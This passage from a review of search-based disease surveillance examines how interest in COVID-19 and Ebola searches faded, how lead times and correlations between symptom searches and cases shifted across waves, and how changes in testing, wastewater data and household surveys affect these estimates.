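where *t* is the number of days since 22 January. It fell from nearly ten hours towards a floor of just under six, and the part above the floor halved every 2.2 days. After 18 February the decline was slower.

This is again a fast fall followed by a slow one, but it describes single hashtags, and interest in COVID-19 as a whole may have behaved differently. COVID-19 hashtags soon took up 30% to 70% of the list, and when dozens of new ones arrive each day, each stays for less time even if people care as much as before. Cui and Kertész also found signs that Weibo intervened in the ranking, since some hashtags stayed at rank 29 or 34 for unusually long and then vanished. The figure of 0.31 per day is therefore a poor guide to how fast people stop searching for symptoms.

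### From the first wave to Omicron

*Public interest trends for Covid-19 and alignment with the disease trajectory* (Ziakas and Mylonakis, 2023) tracked Google searches for "coronavirus" and "covid" from January 2020 to November 2022 in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain and Germany. Interest peaked in March 2020 in all six countries and fell below 20% of the peak within three months. It then fluctuated around that level until the end of 2021.

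A fall from 100 to 20 in three months averages about 1.8% a day. If interest had kept falling at that rate until December 2021, it would have reached about one hundred-thousandth of its peak. A model with a constant decay rate, fitted to the spring of 2020, would therefore be badly wrong within a year.

The arrival of the Omicron variant at the end of 2021 interrupted the plateau. Searches spiked in all six countries, one to three weeks before cases peaked. The spike was short and stayed below the level of March 2020, even though the Omicron wave had far more reported cases. Interest then dropped to about 10% of the peak and stayed there until the data ended.

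*Public interest trends for COVID-19 and pandemic trajectory* (Ziakas and Mylonakis, 2024) found the same pattern in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia. It ranked the weeks by level of interest in each place and measured how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.94 across the states and 0.88 across six countries. Local epidemics did not rise and fall together to that degree, so much of the interest was probably a response to national and international news. Gozzi and colleagues cite a similar result for the Zika epidemic of 2016, when attention in US states rose and fell together regardless of local risk.

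Searches about COVID-19 also peaked early in other countries and did not return to that level in later waves. *Assessing the online search behavior for COVID-19 outbreak* covers Iran from February 2020 to early January 2021. All the COVID-19 terms in the study peaked in the first eight weeks and then declined, while weekly cases rose. *Geographic social inequalities in information-seeking response to the COVID-19 pandemic in China* reports that each new outbreak revived searches on Baidu, the country's main search engine, but none of the revivals reached the peak of January 2020. The later Chinese outbreaks were less severe, so the lower peaks there are weaker evidence of fading interest.

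### Repeated outbreaks of Ebola

Because Ebola outbreaks recur, they show how public interest changes over more than a decade. *Public Information Demand During the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* (Öztürk and Aylı, 2026) tracked worldwide Google searches for "Ebola" from January 2013 to July 2026.

| Outbreak | Cases | Highest search volume |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa, 2014–2016 | over 28,600 | 100 |
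| Eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2018–2020 | 3,481 | 5 |
| Uganda, 2022 | 164 | 1 or less |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, 2026 | over 3,300 by July | 6 |

Google searches for Ebola peaked in October 2014, about seven months after the West African epidemic began. Within a year of the epidemic's start, they had fallen close to their old level, although the virus was still spreading. The 2018–2020 outbreak had an eighth as many cases as the West African epidemic but only a twentieth of the peak searches. Fading interest may explain part of the difference, but geography may too, because in 2014 the virus also reached the United States, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom, where many more people use Google.

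The 2026 outbreak does not fit a steady decline in attention from one outbreak to the next. It had about as many cases as the 2018–2020 outbreak but a slightly higher peak in attention (6 compared with 5), although the scale is too coarse to read much into that difference. Öztürk and Aylı suggest several possible reasons for the higher peak, including that the outbreak involves a species of the virus with no licensed vaccine, that it crossed a border, and that people have followed epidemics more closely since COVID-19. It seems that interest in a familiar disease can return when the threat looks new, as it did for COVID-19 when Omicron arrived.

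### Disease names and symptoms

Most of these figures describe searches for a disease's name. Searches for its symptoms may not fall at the same rate, because fewer of them are prompted by news.

The Finnish Health Library's "New coronavirus" article lost most of its readers after March 2020, but its article on smell disorders had a much smaller surge in the first place. According to Mukka and colleagues, readers opened the smell article 2,148 times in the first week of 2020, before the epidemic reached Finland, 4,195 times in its busiest week, at the end of March, and 1,468 times in its quietest week, in June. About half of its peak consisted of readers it would probably have had anyway, whereas the coronavirus article received 17% of its openings over the 49-week study in a single week. Openings of an article on taste disorders were highest in the last week of November, when reported cases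 also peaked, but the library had published that article only in May, so some of the increase may come from readers discovering it.

Symptom searches can also fall because the disease changes. Marty, Ramos-Maqueda and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of the COVID-19 pandemic through the lens of google searches*, examined 221 countries and territories from 2020 to 2022. In South Africa, searches for "loss of smell" rose with each of the first three waves but were few after Omicron appeared in November 2021, while searches for "COVID symptoms" continued to rise and fall with cases. Omicron causes loss of smell less often, so fewer patients had that symptom to look up, though those who did may have been as likely to search as before. A researcher who followed only "loss of smell" could mistake the change in the virus for a loss of interest.

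*Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms* reports that US searches for cough, sore throat and stomach pain grew two- to fivefold between 2004 and 2019, while doctor visits for these symptoms stayed level or fell. This growth of roughly 5% to 11% a year hardly matters within one wave, but over three years it would add 15% to 38% to search volume and could hide part of a decline in search propensity.

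People also change the words they search for. *Understanding Health Communication Through Google Trends and News Coverage for COVID-19* found that "covid-19" overtook "coronavirus" as a search term in eight countries around April 2020. A chart of "coronavirus" alone therefore makes interest seem to fall faster than it did. Ziakas and Mylonakis avoided this in their state-level study by combining the two terms.

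### Why interest falls

Interest in COVID-19 fell below 20% of its peak by the middle of 2020, before there were vaccines and before most people had caught the virus, so a lower sense of danger can hardly explain this early decline. A lack of news cannot explain the drop in the spring of 2020 either, because Gozzi and colleagues found that coverage remained heavy.

One remaining explanation is that people had learned what they wanted to know. *Forecasting and Surveillance of COVID-19 Spread Using Google Trends*, a literature review, points out that people learned about symptoms and protection from their first searches and from government announcements. Searches for hand sanitizer fit this explanation. People have to keep buying it after they have learned what the coronavirus is, and searches for it stayed high in the early weeks when searches for "coronavirus" did not.

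Another explanation is habituation, in which the same news provokes less reaction each time. In the model of Gozzi and colleagues, the effect of past coverage wears off after some days, so attention should recover if coverage pauses. This fits habituation better than learning, because people who know the symptoms do not forget them in a week. But the data cover only about three months, in which coverage never paused for long, so they are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

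Habituation and learning affect estimates of infection differently. People who are tired of the news may still look up their own fever, so habituation mainly reduces searches by healthy people. Learning makes sick people less likely to search as well.

Lower perceived danger better explains the second decline, from about 20% of the peak to about 10% during 2022. By then most people in these countries had some protection from vaccines or earlier infection, and doctors had treatments. Ziakas and Mylonakis cite polling in which two thirds of Americans saw little or no risk in returning to their old lives. Governments were lifting the last restrictions at the same time, and news coverage had probably shrunk, so the separate effects are hard to measure.

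### Why these curves are not the search propensity

None of these series measures how likely ill people are to search. Google counts "covid vaccine" and "covid test near me" towards "covid", and healthy people may search for these too. Suppose that of every 100 searches at the peak, 95 came from healthy people and 5 from ill people. If healthy people's searches then fell to 15, while the number of ill people and their searches stayed the same, the total would fall to 20, as it did after March 2020, even though ill people were just as likely to search as before.

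A model that used the decline in "covid" searches to measure how far people's propensity to search had fallen would therefore probably overcorrect. To offset the fall from 100 to 20, it would multiply symptom searches by five. If the propensity had only halved, the model would estimate 2.5 times the true number of infections.

### Health questions that move to chatbots

People can also stop searching because they ask elsewhere, such as an AI chatbot. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports a Rock Health survey of about 8,000 US adults in December 2025, in which 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information, twice the share of a year earlier. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) also found that 32% had done so in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*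 (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that a quarter use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Search engines are still the most common first stop for health information, named by 24% of Americans in a YouGov survey.

These surveys show that many people use chatbots for health questions, but not how many searches the chatbots have replaced. The closest measurement covers searches on all topics. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed 45,386 US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household began using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, but 20 to 30 weeks later they were down by about 39% of the earlier average. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of roughly 20%.

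Households choose when to start using a chatbot, so other changes in their lives could explain part of the drop. Shi and colleagues also looked at people who already used ChatGPT and gained its web search feature on 5 February 2025, a date set by OpenAI. They detected no overall change in conventional searches, though households that had searched little before cut theirs by about 36%. The effect on total search volume was small at the time, because ChatGPT reached at most about 8% of active households in any month. If those households searched as much as others and all cut their searches by 39%, the total would have fallen by about 3%. The effect is probably larger now, since OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's in November 2026.

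Even a large move to chatbots would not necessarily lower relative search volume, because people may move their other questions too. If symptom searches and total searches both fall by 20%, symptom searches keep the same share of the total. If symptom searches fall by 40% instead, their share falls by a quarter, which looks the same in the data as a loss of interest. Xu, Du and Gardner found that symptom searches predict hospital admissions less well as chatbot use rises, which suggests that health questions may be moving faster than others, but nobody has yet measured the two rates side by side.

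## How the link between searches and reported cases changed from wave to wave

To find out whether the meaning of a search changes over time, researchers have compared searches with reported cases or hospital admissions through several waves in one place. Reported cases are an imperfect yardstick, because tests find only some infections. That share, the case detection rate, also changes from wave to wave. If *d* is the case detection rate, reported cases equal *d* × *I*. Leaving out background and news-driven searches,

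searches / reported cases = (*p* × *I*) / (*d* × *I*) = *p* / *d*.

The ratio of searches to reported cases halves if ill people become half as likely to search, but it also halves if testing finds twice the share of infections. Many countries tested far more people in late 2020 than in the spring, so the fall in this ratio tends to overstate the fall in *p*. Household surveys and wastewater measurements avoid this problem because they don't depend on who gets tested.

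### Tokyo: fewer searches, more cases

Tokyo had its first wave of COVID-19 in the spring of 2020 and a larger one that summer. In *Early Warning of COVID-19 Hotspots using Mobility of High Risk Users*, Yabe, Tsubouchi and Ukkusuri (2020) followed about 450,000 Yahoo Japan users through both waves. They classed a user as high-risk after more than three search sessions related to COVID-19. A session counted if it included one of 186 symptom phrases, such as "coronavirus high fever", or a type of medical institution together with a place name.

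The number of high-risk users rose before both waves, but it rose less before the summer wave, which had many more reported cases. Yabe and colleagues conclude that people had become used to the disease and looked up its symptoms less often. More testing may also explain part of the gap between searches and reported cases. Later work on Tokyo tried to correct for the decline in searches with a neural network.

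Within each wave, searches still followed cases fairly well. The correlation between high-risk users and daily cases was 0.894 in the first wave, with searches shifted forward by 8 days, and 0.719 in the second, with a shift of 16 days. Multiplying the signal by crowding, measured as the number of other people each high-risk user came near, raised the second-wave correlation to 0.770 but lowered the first-wave one to 0.840.

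Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, and multiplying one of them by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged. A formula from the first wave could therefore have failed in the second despite the correlation of 0.719. In the invented two-wave example, searches have a correlation of 1 with cases in each wave, yet the estimate for wave 2 is 60% too low. Calculating a separate correlation for each wave cannot reveal this error in level.

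A forecaster who still assumed a lead of 8 days would also have expected the summer peak about 8 days too early. Fading attention could produce this longer lead. By the formula for the timing error, a wave with a *σ* of 20 days gains 8 days of lead if *p* falls by 2% a day. But slower testing or a change in who was searching could have the same effect, and two waves are too few to tell these explanations apart.

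### South Korea: from positive to negative

In *Predicting New Daily COVID-19 Cases and Deaths Using Search Engine Query Data*, Husnayain, Shim and colleagues (2021) used 12 search terms from the Korean search engine NAVER. They built models for the first 3, 6, 12 and 18 months of the epidemic, starting in January 2020, fitting each on the first 80% of the days and testing it on the rest. The models could also use recent cases and deaths, and mobility data from Google and Apple.

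In the 3-month data, daily cases had a correlation of 0.83 with searches for "thermometer" and also with searches for "Shincheonji", the religious group at the centre of the country's first large outbreak. In the 6-month data, the correlation for "thermometer" was 0.70. In the 12-month data, no search term had a strong correlation with cases, and in the 18-month data the most notable correlation was −0.55, for "disposable mask". All four datasets start in January 2020, so the longer ones include the early months, and the correlations for 2021 alone could have been quite different.

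The search terms' coefficients also changed with the length of the model. They were larger than those for recent cases or mobility in the 3- and 6-month models, but shrank in the longer models, where those for mobility and recent deaths were larger. Eight of the 12 terms, including "coronavirus" and "face mask", had negative coefficients, so the model lowered its forecast when people searched for them more. Over the same period, the number of COVID-19 terms among NAVER's ten most popular health searches fell from nine in the spring of 2020 to two in November and December, as a large winter wave was building, then rose to three or four in 2021.

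This evidence has limits. Coefficients depend on the units of each variable, so comparing the coefficient of a search term with that of a mobility index is rough. Husnayain and colleagues also did not compare their models with versions that had no search terms. Most of the terms concern supplies, and someone who has bought a thermometer does not need to search for one again if they fall ill later, so the decline is weak evidence about how likely people were to search for a symptom.

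The study shows how badly a fitted link can fail in new conditions. The best 12-month model had a typical error (root mean square error) of 48 cases a day on the data used to fit it and 366 on the test days, which fell in the winter wave. One of the 6-month models had a typical error of about 569,000 cases a day on its test data, when South Korea was averaging fewer than 80. This model was a Poisson regression, which normally predicts the exponential of a weighted sum, so a modest change in one input can change the forecast enormously.

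### The lead is not fixed

Mellor, Overton and colleagues (2023) found that digital indicators led English hospital admissions by 5 to 20 days (*Understanding the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19 across successive waves*). They compared admissions at 121 hospital trusts, the local groups of hospitals in England's health service, with 84 Google search terms and several other sources. The data cover the three Omicron waves between late 2021 and August 2022.

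They measured the lead in three ways. A Granger test checks whether an indicator improves a prediction made from past admissions alone. With *A* for admissions and *X* for the indicator, the model is

*A*(*t*) = *a*<sub>1</sub>*A*(*t* − 1) + … + *a*<sub>3</sub>*A*(*t* − 3) + *b*<sub>1</sub>*X*(*t* − 1) + … + *b*<sub>3</sub>*X*(*t* − 3) + error,

and the test asks whether the *b* terms are all zero. Cross-correlation shifts one series by up to 30 days and picks the shift with the highest correlation. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses time so that each day in one series matches a similar day in the other, which lets the lead vary within a wave.

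Google searches led admissions at most trusts, but even the best indicators showed no clear lead at several. In the first Omicron wave, the time shift that best aligned Google searches with admissions varied widely from trust to trust. The estimated lead also depended on the method. For rare symptoms in the second Omicron wave, time warping gave a lead of more than 10 days, while cross-correlation gave a smaller one. Mellor and colleagues advise against building a forecast on a single fixed lead. Their comparison is weakest for the third wave, because the Google data stopped before that wave ended.

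Hospital admissions are less sensitive than reported cases to changes in testing, but their link to searches can change for other reasons. Young people rarely need hospital care, so if a wave starts among them and reaches older people later, searches will run further ahead of admissions even if everyone searches as before. Vaccination and new variants also change the share of infections that lead to a hospital stay.

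Radziwon, Lubiejewski and colleagues (2023), in *Internet searching may predict novel symptoms, but not new outbreaks*, compared searches for 13 symptoms in Poland with daily cases in five waves from March 2020 to March 2022. For loss of smell and taste, the best lead fell from 12 days in the autumn of 2020 to 5 days in later waves, the opposite of the change in Tokyo. Marty and colleagues found a similar decline across countries.

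| Place | Searches | Earlier lead over cases | Later lead over cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Users with repeated COVID-19 searches | 8 days (February–May 2020) | 16 days (June–September 2020) |
| Poland | Loss of smell or taste | 12 days (October 2020–January 2021) | 5 days (February–May 2021 and January–March 2022) |
| Median of all countries with data | "Loss of smell" | 11 days (2020) | About 3 to 6 days (from 2021) |

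Faster testing is the most likely reason for the shorter leads. If people get a test result two days after they fall ill instead of nine, the lead shrinks by a week. Radziwon and colleagues also point to the shorter incubation period of later variants, but that should matter little, because people search after symptoms appear, when incubation is already over.

In Poland, the lead did not shrink steadily for every symptom. For fever, the best lead across the five waves was 12, 12, 5, 12 and 5 days. Much of this variation may be due to chance, especially as the researchers tested only seven possible leads.

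The preprint of the multi-country study contains similar evidence. In its supplement, Marty and colleagues shifted searches relative to cases by up to 21 days in either direction and kept the shift that gave the best match. For "loss of taste" in 2020, that shift was at the 21-day limit in at least a quarter of the 99 countries. For "loss of smell" in 2021, the best shifts ranged from searches leading cases by 21 days to trailing them by 21 days. So in many countries, the "best lead" was probably just the shift at which two noisy curves happened to line up.

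### Terms that stop working

The most useful search terms changed within a few years. In the published multi-country study, searches for loss of smell and taste had the strongest correlations with reported cases in 2020 and 2021, but their median correlation was close to zero in 2022. Correlations for the broader phrase "COVID symptoms" fell less. A quarter of countries had correlations above 0.30 in 2020, 0.29 in 2021 and 0.27 in 2022, though the link weakened in the second half of 2022. Marty and colleagues got similar results when they replaced cases with excess deaths, so changes in testing are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

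The correlation between searches for "coronavirus" and reported cases was negative in most countries in 2020 and positive in most in 2021 and 2022. Searches peaked in March 2020 and then fell while cases grew. After that first shock, searches could rise and fall with local waves. A model that learned from all of 2020 that more searches mean fewer cases would have had the relationship backwards in 2021.

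In Poland, the symptoms whose searches best tracked reported cases changed almost completely between waves. During the first months of 2020, searches for none of the 13 symptoms had a significant positive correlation with cases, because interest was falling from its initial peak while case numbers stayed low. In the four later waves, searches for 5, 7, 4 and 7 of the symptoms did. Searches for loss of smell and taste tracked cases best until late 2021. In the Omicron wave of early 2022, searches for fever, sore throat, headache and a blocked nose did so instead, and by that spring searches for smell and taste loss had almost stopped. This fits the change in the disease, because Omicron patients more often had a fever and a sore throat.

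Searches for common symptoms can also reflect other illnesses. Polish searches for "cough", for example, also peaked in September 2021 and April 2022, independently of the COVID-19 waves. Few other respiratory viruses were circulating during the restrictions of 2020 and early 2021, so a search for a cough was more likely to concern COVID-19. When those viruses returned, searches unrelated to COVID-19 rose again.

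### Early warnings in three Italian regions

A term can also be useful as an alarm, even if it is a poor measure of how many people are ill. Porcu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Web-based surveillance of respiratory infection outbreaks*, tested this in Lombardy, Marche and Sicily over 2020 and 2021. They used weekly searches from 2015 to 2019 to predict how many people would normally search for five symptoms at each time of year. Then they calculated a running average of the excess over that prediction,

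*z*(*t*) = 0.05 × excess(*t*) + 0.95 × *z*(*t* − 1),

and raised an alarm whenever *z* went outside its normal range. Because each week counts for only 5%, a single odd week rarely triggers an alarm.

Searches for fever, cough and sore throat gave useful warnings of coming waves, but those for loss of smell and taste did not. Few people searched for loss of smell before 2020, so the model probably classed any searches for it during the pandemic as abnormal, whether or not the searchers were ill.

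The researchers then raised an alarm whenever any of the five symptoms was unusual. In Lombardy, about 80% of the alarms in quiet weeks were followed by a new wave within eight weeks, and about 20% were false. Sicily's figure was also about 80%, but this means much less because its waves came so close together that nearly any quiet week preceded one. The next table, calculated from the study's counts, compares the alarms with random guessing.

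| Region | Weeks outside a wave | All such weeks followed by a wave within eight weeks | Those with an alarm followed by a wave within eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | 63 | about 48% | 82% |
| Marche | 56 | at most 43% | 49% |
| Sicily | 36 | about 75% | 89% |

Searches added the most information in Lombardy, less in Sicily and very little in Marche. Porcu and colleagues suggest that home internet access explains the difference, since 84% of households had it in Lombardy. But more households had it in Marche (81%) than in Sicily (75%), where searches added more information. Marche also has far fewer people, so its search figures are probably noisier.

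A lead of seven or eight weeks is also much longer than the gap between falling ill and getting a test, so many of these alarms must have come from people who fell ill well before the wave officially began, perhaps during slow early spread or with another infection.

### Correlations that last a few weeks

The link can also appear and disappear within a single wave. Asseo and colleagues compared searches with new cases across Italy's regions and across US states, one week at a time. In the week of 11 to 17 March 2020, the correlation across Italian regions was 0.97 for smell loss and 0.91 for taste loss. Across US states in the first week of April, it was 0.74 for smell loss and 0.81 for taste loss. In the weeks they checked in May and August, the correlations were low or too uncertain to interpret. Searches for hearing loss and sight loss, which they included as a control, had low correlations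 with cases throughout.

The correlation between searches and reported cases, calculated for each country in a moving 31-day window, declined gradually in Italy. In the United States it swung up and down, and it gave no steady signal during the second surge, which peaked on 17 July 2020.

The link between reported cases and searches for fever, cough and shortness of breath followed a similar course in *The relationship between Google search interest for pulmonary symptoms and COVID-19 cases* (Cinarka, Uysal and colleagues, 2021), which covers Turkey, Italy, Spain, France and the United Kingdom from January to August 2020. The study used dynamic conditional correlation, a method from finance that updates the correlation every day and allows for calm and turbulent periods in each series. During the first wave the correlation reached about 0.90 or more in all five countries, but for fever in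 France it stayed that high only from 14 April to 7 May. The correlations began to fluctuate in May. Statistical tests rejected a constant correlation for every symptom in every country.

Cinarka and colleagues suggest that the symptoms may have become too familiar, or that testing and case definitions changed. But a correlation also falls when there is little to correlate. Suppose that one in five ill people searches throughout, and that unrelated searches vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 100. If daily cases vary with a standard deviation of 2,000 during a wave, searches by ill people vary by 400, and the correlation between searches and cases is

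400 / √(400² + 100²) = 0.97.

In a quiet month, when cases vary by only 200, searches by ill people vary by 40 and the correlation drops to 0.37, even though people are just as likely to search as before. Italy had no strong second surge in the months that Asseo and colleagues studied, so the small variation in cases may largely explain the decline there. The US result is harder to explain this way because cases there rose steeply.

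### Most positive findings come from the first wave

*Forecasting and Surveillance of COVID-19 Spread Using Google Trends* reviewed 54 publications from the first two years of the pandemic. About 83% found that Google Trends could help to forecast or track COVID-19, but 72% used data from January to May 2020. Nine studies had negative results, and most of those attributed the correlations they saw to media coverage or official announcements.

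Spring 2020 was an unusually easy period for testing search-based forecasts, because illness, fear and news coverage all rose within a few weeks, so almost any search related to the disease would have risen with cases. A study that ends in May also cannot test its formula on a second wave. The most common search term in the review, used by 54% of the publications, was "coronavirus", which was negatively correlated with cases in most countries over 2020 as a whole.

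Nearly half of the publications covered several countries, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the methods are robust than the review suggests. Marty and colleagues found that searches for "coronavirus" surged in nearly all countries as the pandemic began, so results from twenty countries in March 2020 are closer to one independent observation than to twenty. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study in which searches predict nothing.

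### Why two unrelated trends look related

The other trap affects every wave. Two series that both rise over a period will have a high correlation even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that searches and cases each rise by one unit a day for *n* days, with independent daily noise of variance *v*. The variance of the shared trend is (*n*² − 1) / 12, so the expected correlation is roughly

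[(*n*² − 1) / 12] / [(*n*² − 1) / 12 + *v*].

Over 60 days the trend has a variance of about 300. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100 and the correlation is about 300 / 400 = 0.75, even though the two series have nothing in common except that both rose. If one rises while the other falls, the correlation is −0.75. Opposite trends may explain some of the negative correlations in South Korea, since any term that people searched for a lot in early 2020 and less afterwards would be negatively correlated with a case count that was higher in 2021.

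Comparing day-to-day changes removes this effect. In the example, the changes have zero correlation on average, because the steady rise is the same every day and only the independent noise varies. Velichko and Mahmoud describe a 2021 study by Sato and colleagues in which a stricter statistical analysis ruled out a substantial share of the symptom terms that had looked predictive under simple correlation.

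Smoothing the data and choosing the best lag make the problem worse. In the raw data for Italy, Cinarka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.295 between fever searches and cases. It rose to 0.899 after they averaged over five days and shifted searches forward by 15 days, the shift that fit best. Some of that increase is legitimate, because people search before they get a test result and daily data are noisy. But the researchers chose the shift after seeing the cases, which a forecaster could not have done. They also warn that media coverage may have created some spurious correlation.

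### Whether searches improve a forecast

A stricter test is whether adding searches makes a forecast more accurate than one based on past cases alone. Velichko and Mahmoud ran this test on the daily series they had stitched together. They fitted two models to the first 60% of a 400-day window and tested both on the rest. One model used the last 14 days of the series to be forecast, and the other also used the last 14 days of searches. Both forecast 1 to 14 days ahead. They then moved the window forward one day and repeated the test until the data ran out.

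They measured the gain with the root mean square error (RMSE) at each horizon *h*:

gain = average over *h* = 1 to 14 of ln[ RMSE without searches / RMSE with searches ].

For "loss of smell" and US cases, the gain was 0.104, so searches cut the error by about 9.9% (1 − e<sup>−0.104</sup>). The benefit grew with the horizon, from 1.4% one day ahead to about 18% two weeks ahead. This makes sense, because tomorrow's cases are easy to predict from today's, while the count two weeks from now will include people who are only now falling ill.

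Most of the other illness-related searches did not help.

| Searches added | Series forecast | Average change in error | Windows in which searches helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loss of smell", US | Reported cases | −9.9% | 64% |
| "Covid symptoms", US | Hospital patients | +1.7% | 57% |
| "Covid test", US | Share of tests that are positive | +7.0% | 18% |
| "Flu", US | Reported cases | +14.9% | 35% |
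| "Loss of smell", worldwide | Reported cases | −1.6% | 31% |
| "Covid symptoms", worldwide | Reported cases | +9.9% | 24% |

Even the best pair improved the forecast in only 64% of the windows. Because neighbouring windows share 399 of their 400 days, that figure describes how long the benefit lasted, not a success rate over hundreds of separate trials. The benchmark was also fairly simple, a set of small decision trees that used only two weeks of past cases, and searches might have improved a stronger one less.

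In the United States, searches for "loss of smell" could still improve forecasts after Omicron had made smell loss rarer. In a window from July 2021 to August 2022, with a test period in the spring and summer of 2022, adding these searches cut the two-week forecast error by 35%. Velichko and Mahmoud chose this window as a typical example of those in which searches improved accuracy, so it does not represent all windows. The model's training period included the first Omicron wave, so it could adjust to the new link between searches and cases. The United States may also have been unusual, since Marty and colleagues report in a preprint that searches for loss of smell rose there with the surge at the end of 2021 but did not in the five other countries they compared.

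The two worldwide searches helped in fewer than a third of the windows. Adding up all countries mixes waves that peak at different times and testing systems that find different shares of infections. Also, only some of the world's searchers use the English phrase "loss of smell", while the case count covers all countries. Velichko and Mahmoud did not test which of these differences mattered most.

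## Searches compared with household surveys and wastewater

Searches per reported case are a poor measure of search propensity when the case detection rate changes, as it did substantially during COVID-19 when testing expanded and then shrank. Household surveys and wastewater provide better comparisons.

### How much case detection changed

Eales, Haw and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months*, estimated the detection rate for England. They used REACT-1, a study that sent swab tests to random samples of the population in 19 rounds between May 2020 and March 2022, with 95,000 to 175,000 participants per round. To estimate new infections from the share of positive swabs, they assumed that a swab detects 79% of infected people and that people test positive for 14 days on average. For example, if 1% of a city of one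 million test positive, about 10,000 / 0.79 = 12,700 people are infected, and about 12,700 / 14 = 900 become infected each day. If the city reports 300 cases a day, testing finds about a third of infections.

By this method, testing found about 20% of infections in May and June 2020 and about 30% from August to December, after England opened testing to the wider public. The share was 57.6% in the first half of 2021 and 33.8% from September 2021 to March 2022.

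The next table combines three of these rates with invented numbers of infections and searches. It assumes that every infected person has symptoms and leaves out searches by healthy people.

| Period | New infections a day | Search propensity | Searches | Case detection rate | Reported cases | Searches per reported case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2020 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 1.00 |
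| January–July 2021 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 | 57.6% | 5,760 | 0.35 |
| September 2021–March 2022 | 30,000 | 0.12 | 3,600 | 33.8% | 10,140 | 0.36 |

Between the spring of 2020 and early 2021, searches per reported case fall by 65%, although ill people search as often as before. Ill people then search 40% less by the following winter, but searches per reported case barely change. A model calibrated on reported cases in early 2021 would therefore still predict reported cases correctly a year later. But anyone who used it to estimate infections, with the detection rate of early 2021, would get 18,000 a day instead of 30,000.

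The exact detection rates are uncertain. In *Ascertainment rate of SARS-CoV-2 infections from healthcare and community testing*, Colman, Puspitarani and colleagues used a different random survey, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), to estimate that testing found 20% to 40% of infections in the UK. They found a higher detection rate for the first Omicron subvariant, BA.1, than for earlier variants, whereas Eales and colleagues found that the rate fell sharply from December 2021, when rapid tests were running short. Both studies found lower detection by the time BA.2, the next subvariant, was spreading in spring 2022. Free tests for the general public in England ended on 1 April 2022, according to Wandsworth Council's *COVID-19 testing* page.

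Other countries also detected fewer infections as testing shrank. In the United States, reported cases per unit of virus in wastewater were high during the large waves and declined steadily after early 2022, according to *Statistical Relationship Between Wastewater Data and Case Notifications for COVID-19 Surveillance*. Javanmardi, Neusser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking* that the amount of virus per reported case in Munich rose markedly after mandatory testing ended in March 2023. It fell back towards its old level in the next two winters, when people with symptoms more often saw a doctor and got tested, and rose again in spring and summer. Where detection follows this seasonal pattern, searches per reported case would rise every summer even if ill people searched at the same rate all year.

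The timing of reported cases also shifted. Eales and colleagues estimated that cases in England trailed the share of positive swabs by 3 days in 2020, led it by 7 days in the first half of 2021, and trailed it by 1 day the following winter. If the timing of searches relative to infections had stayed the same, their lead over reported cases would have shrunk by ten days between 2020 and the first half of 2021. This is consistent with the shorter leads found in Poland and in the multi-country study from 2021. Part of the ten days may be an artefact, because a steady change in the detection rate shifts the estimated lag, just as fading attention makes searches look early.

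### What surveys and wastewater can reveal about searches

A survey that estimates incidence, *I*, lets researchers track changes in search propensity. With *V* for relative search volume, and leaving out background and news-driven searches,

*V* / *I* = constant × *p*.

The constant is unknown because Google does not publish search counts, so the ratio cannot show whether *p* is 0.20 or 0.08. But if the scale of *V* stays the same, a ratio that halves between two winters means that *p* has halved. The obstacle is the cost of the survey, which was £988.5 million for the ONS survey between April 2020 and March 2023, according to *Comparison of Virus Watch COVID-19 Positivity, Incidence, and Hospitalization Rates*.

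Wastewater is cheaper. Infected people shed the virus in their stool whether or not they get tested, and laboratories measure its genetic material in sewage. Rain dilutes the samples, so the Munich team corrected for this with a plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers. If *s* is the amount of virus that each infection adds to the sewage, the amount of virus is *s* × *I*, and

searches / virus = constant × *p* / *s*.

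Estimating infections from wastewater replaces the unknown detection rate with an unknown shedding rate. Shedding does not depend on the supply of tests, but it can change with vaccination and new variants. Readings also depend on the laboratory method. When Javanmardi and colleagues compared a new method with the old one on seven samples, the new reading was typically 0.62 times the old one, but in some samples it was higher. They analysed the periods before and after the switch separately because joining them could have created a false drop in infections.

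### A household survey in England

The comparison by Asplin and colleagues uses the Winter COVID-19 Infection Study, which the UK Health Security Agency and the ONS ran in England from 13 November 2023 to 7 March 2024. The 111,752 participants, aged three and over, filled in 386,343 questionnaires, about one a month each. They reported their symptoms from the past seven days and the date they fell ill.

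The researchers could not simply count the dates, because each person gave one date for all symptoms. They also could not tell how many people had been at risk of reporting any given date. Instead they estimated incidence in three steps:

1. They estimated the share of people with each symptom on each day, by age group and region, and weighted the results to match the census, because participants were older and wealthier than the population.
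2. They estimated the average duration of each symptom in each age group, leaving out episodes longer than 60 days.
3. They divided prevalence by average duration and moved the resulting curve back in time to allow for the duration.

For searches, they used Google's symptom dataset and removed the effects of weekdays and public holidays. They then compared the daily growth rates of the two series and shifted one against the other by up to 17 days to find the best match.

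| Symptom | Days by which searches trailed symptoms (90% interval) | Highest growth-rate correlation in any age group |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3 (−1 to 6) | 0.84 (ages 3–17) |
| Sore throat | 4 (2 to 5) | 0.85 (ages 35–44) |
| Cough | 5 (0 to 8) | 0.51 (ages 3–34) |
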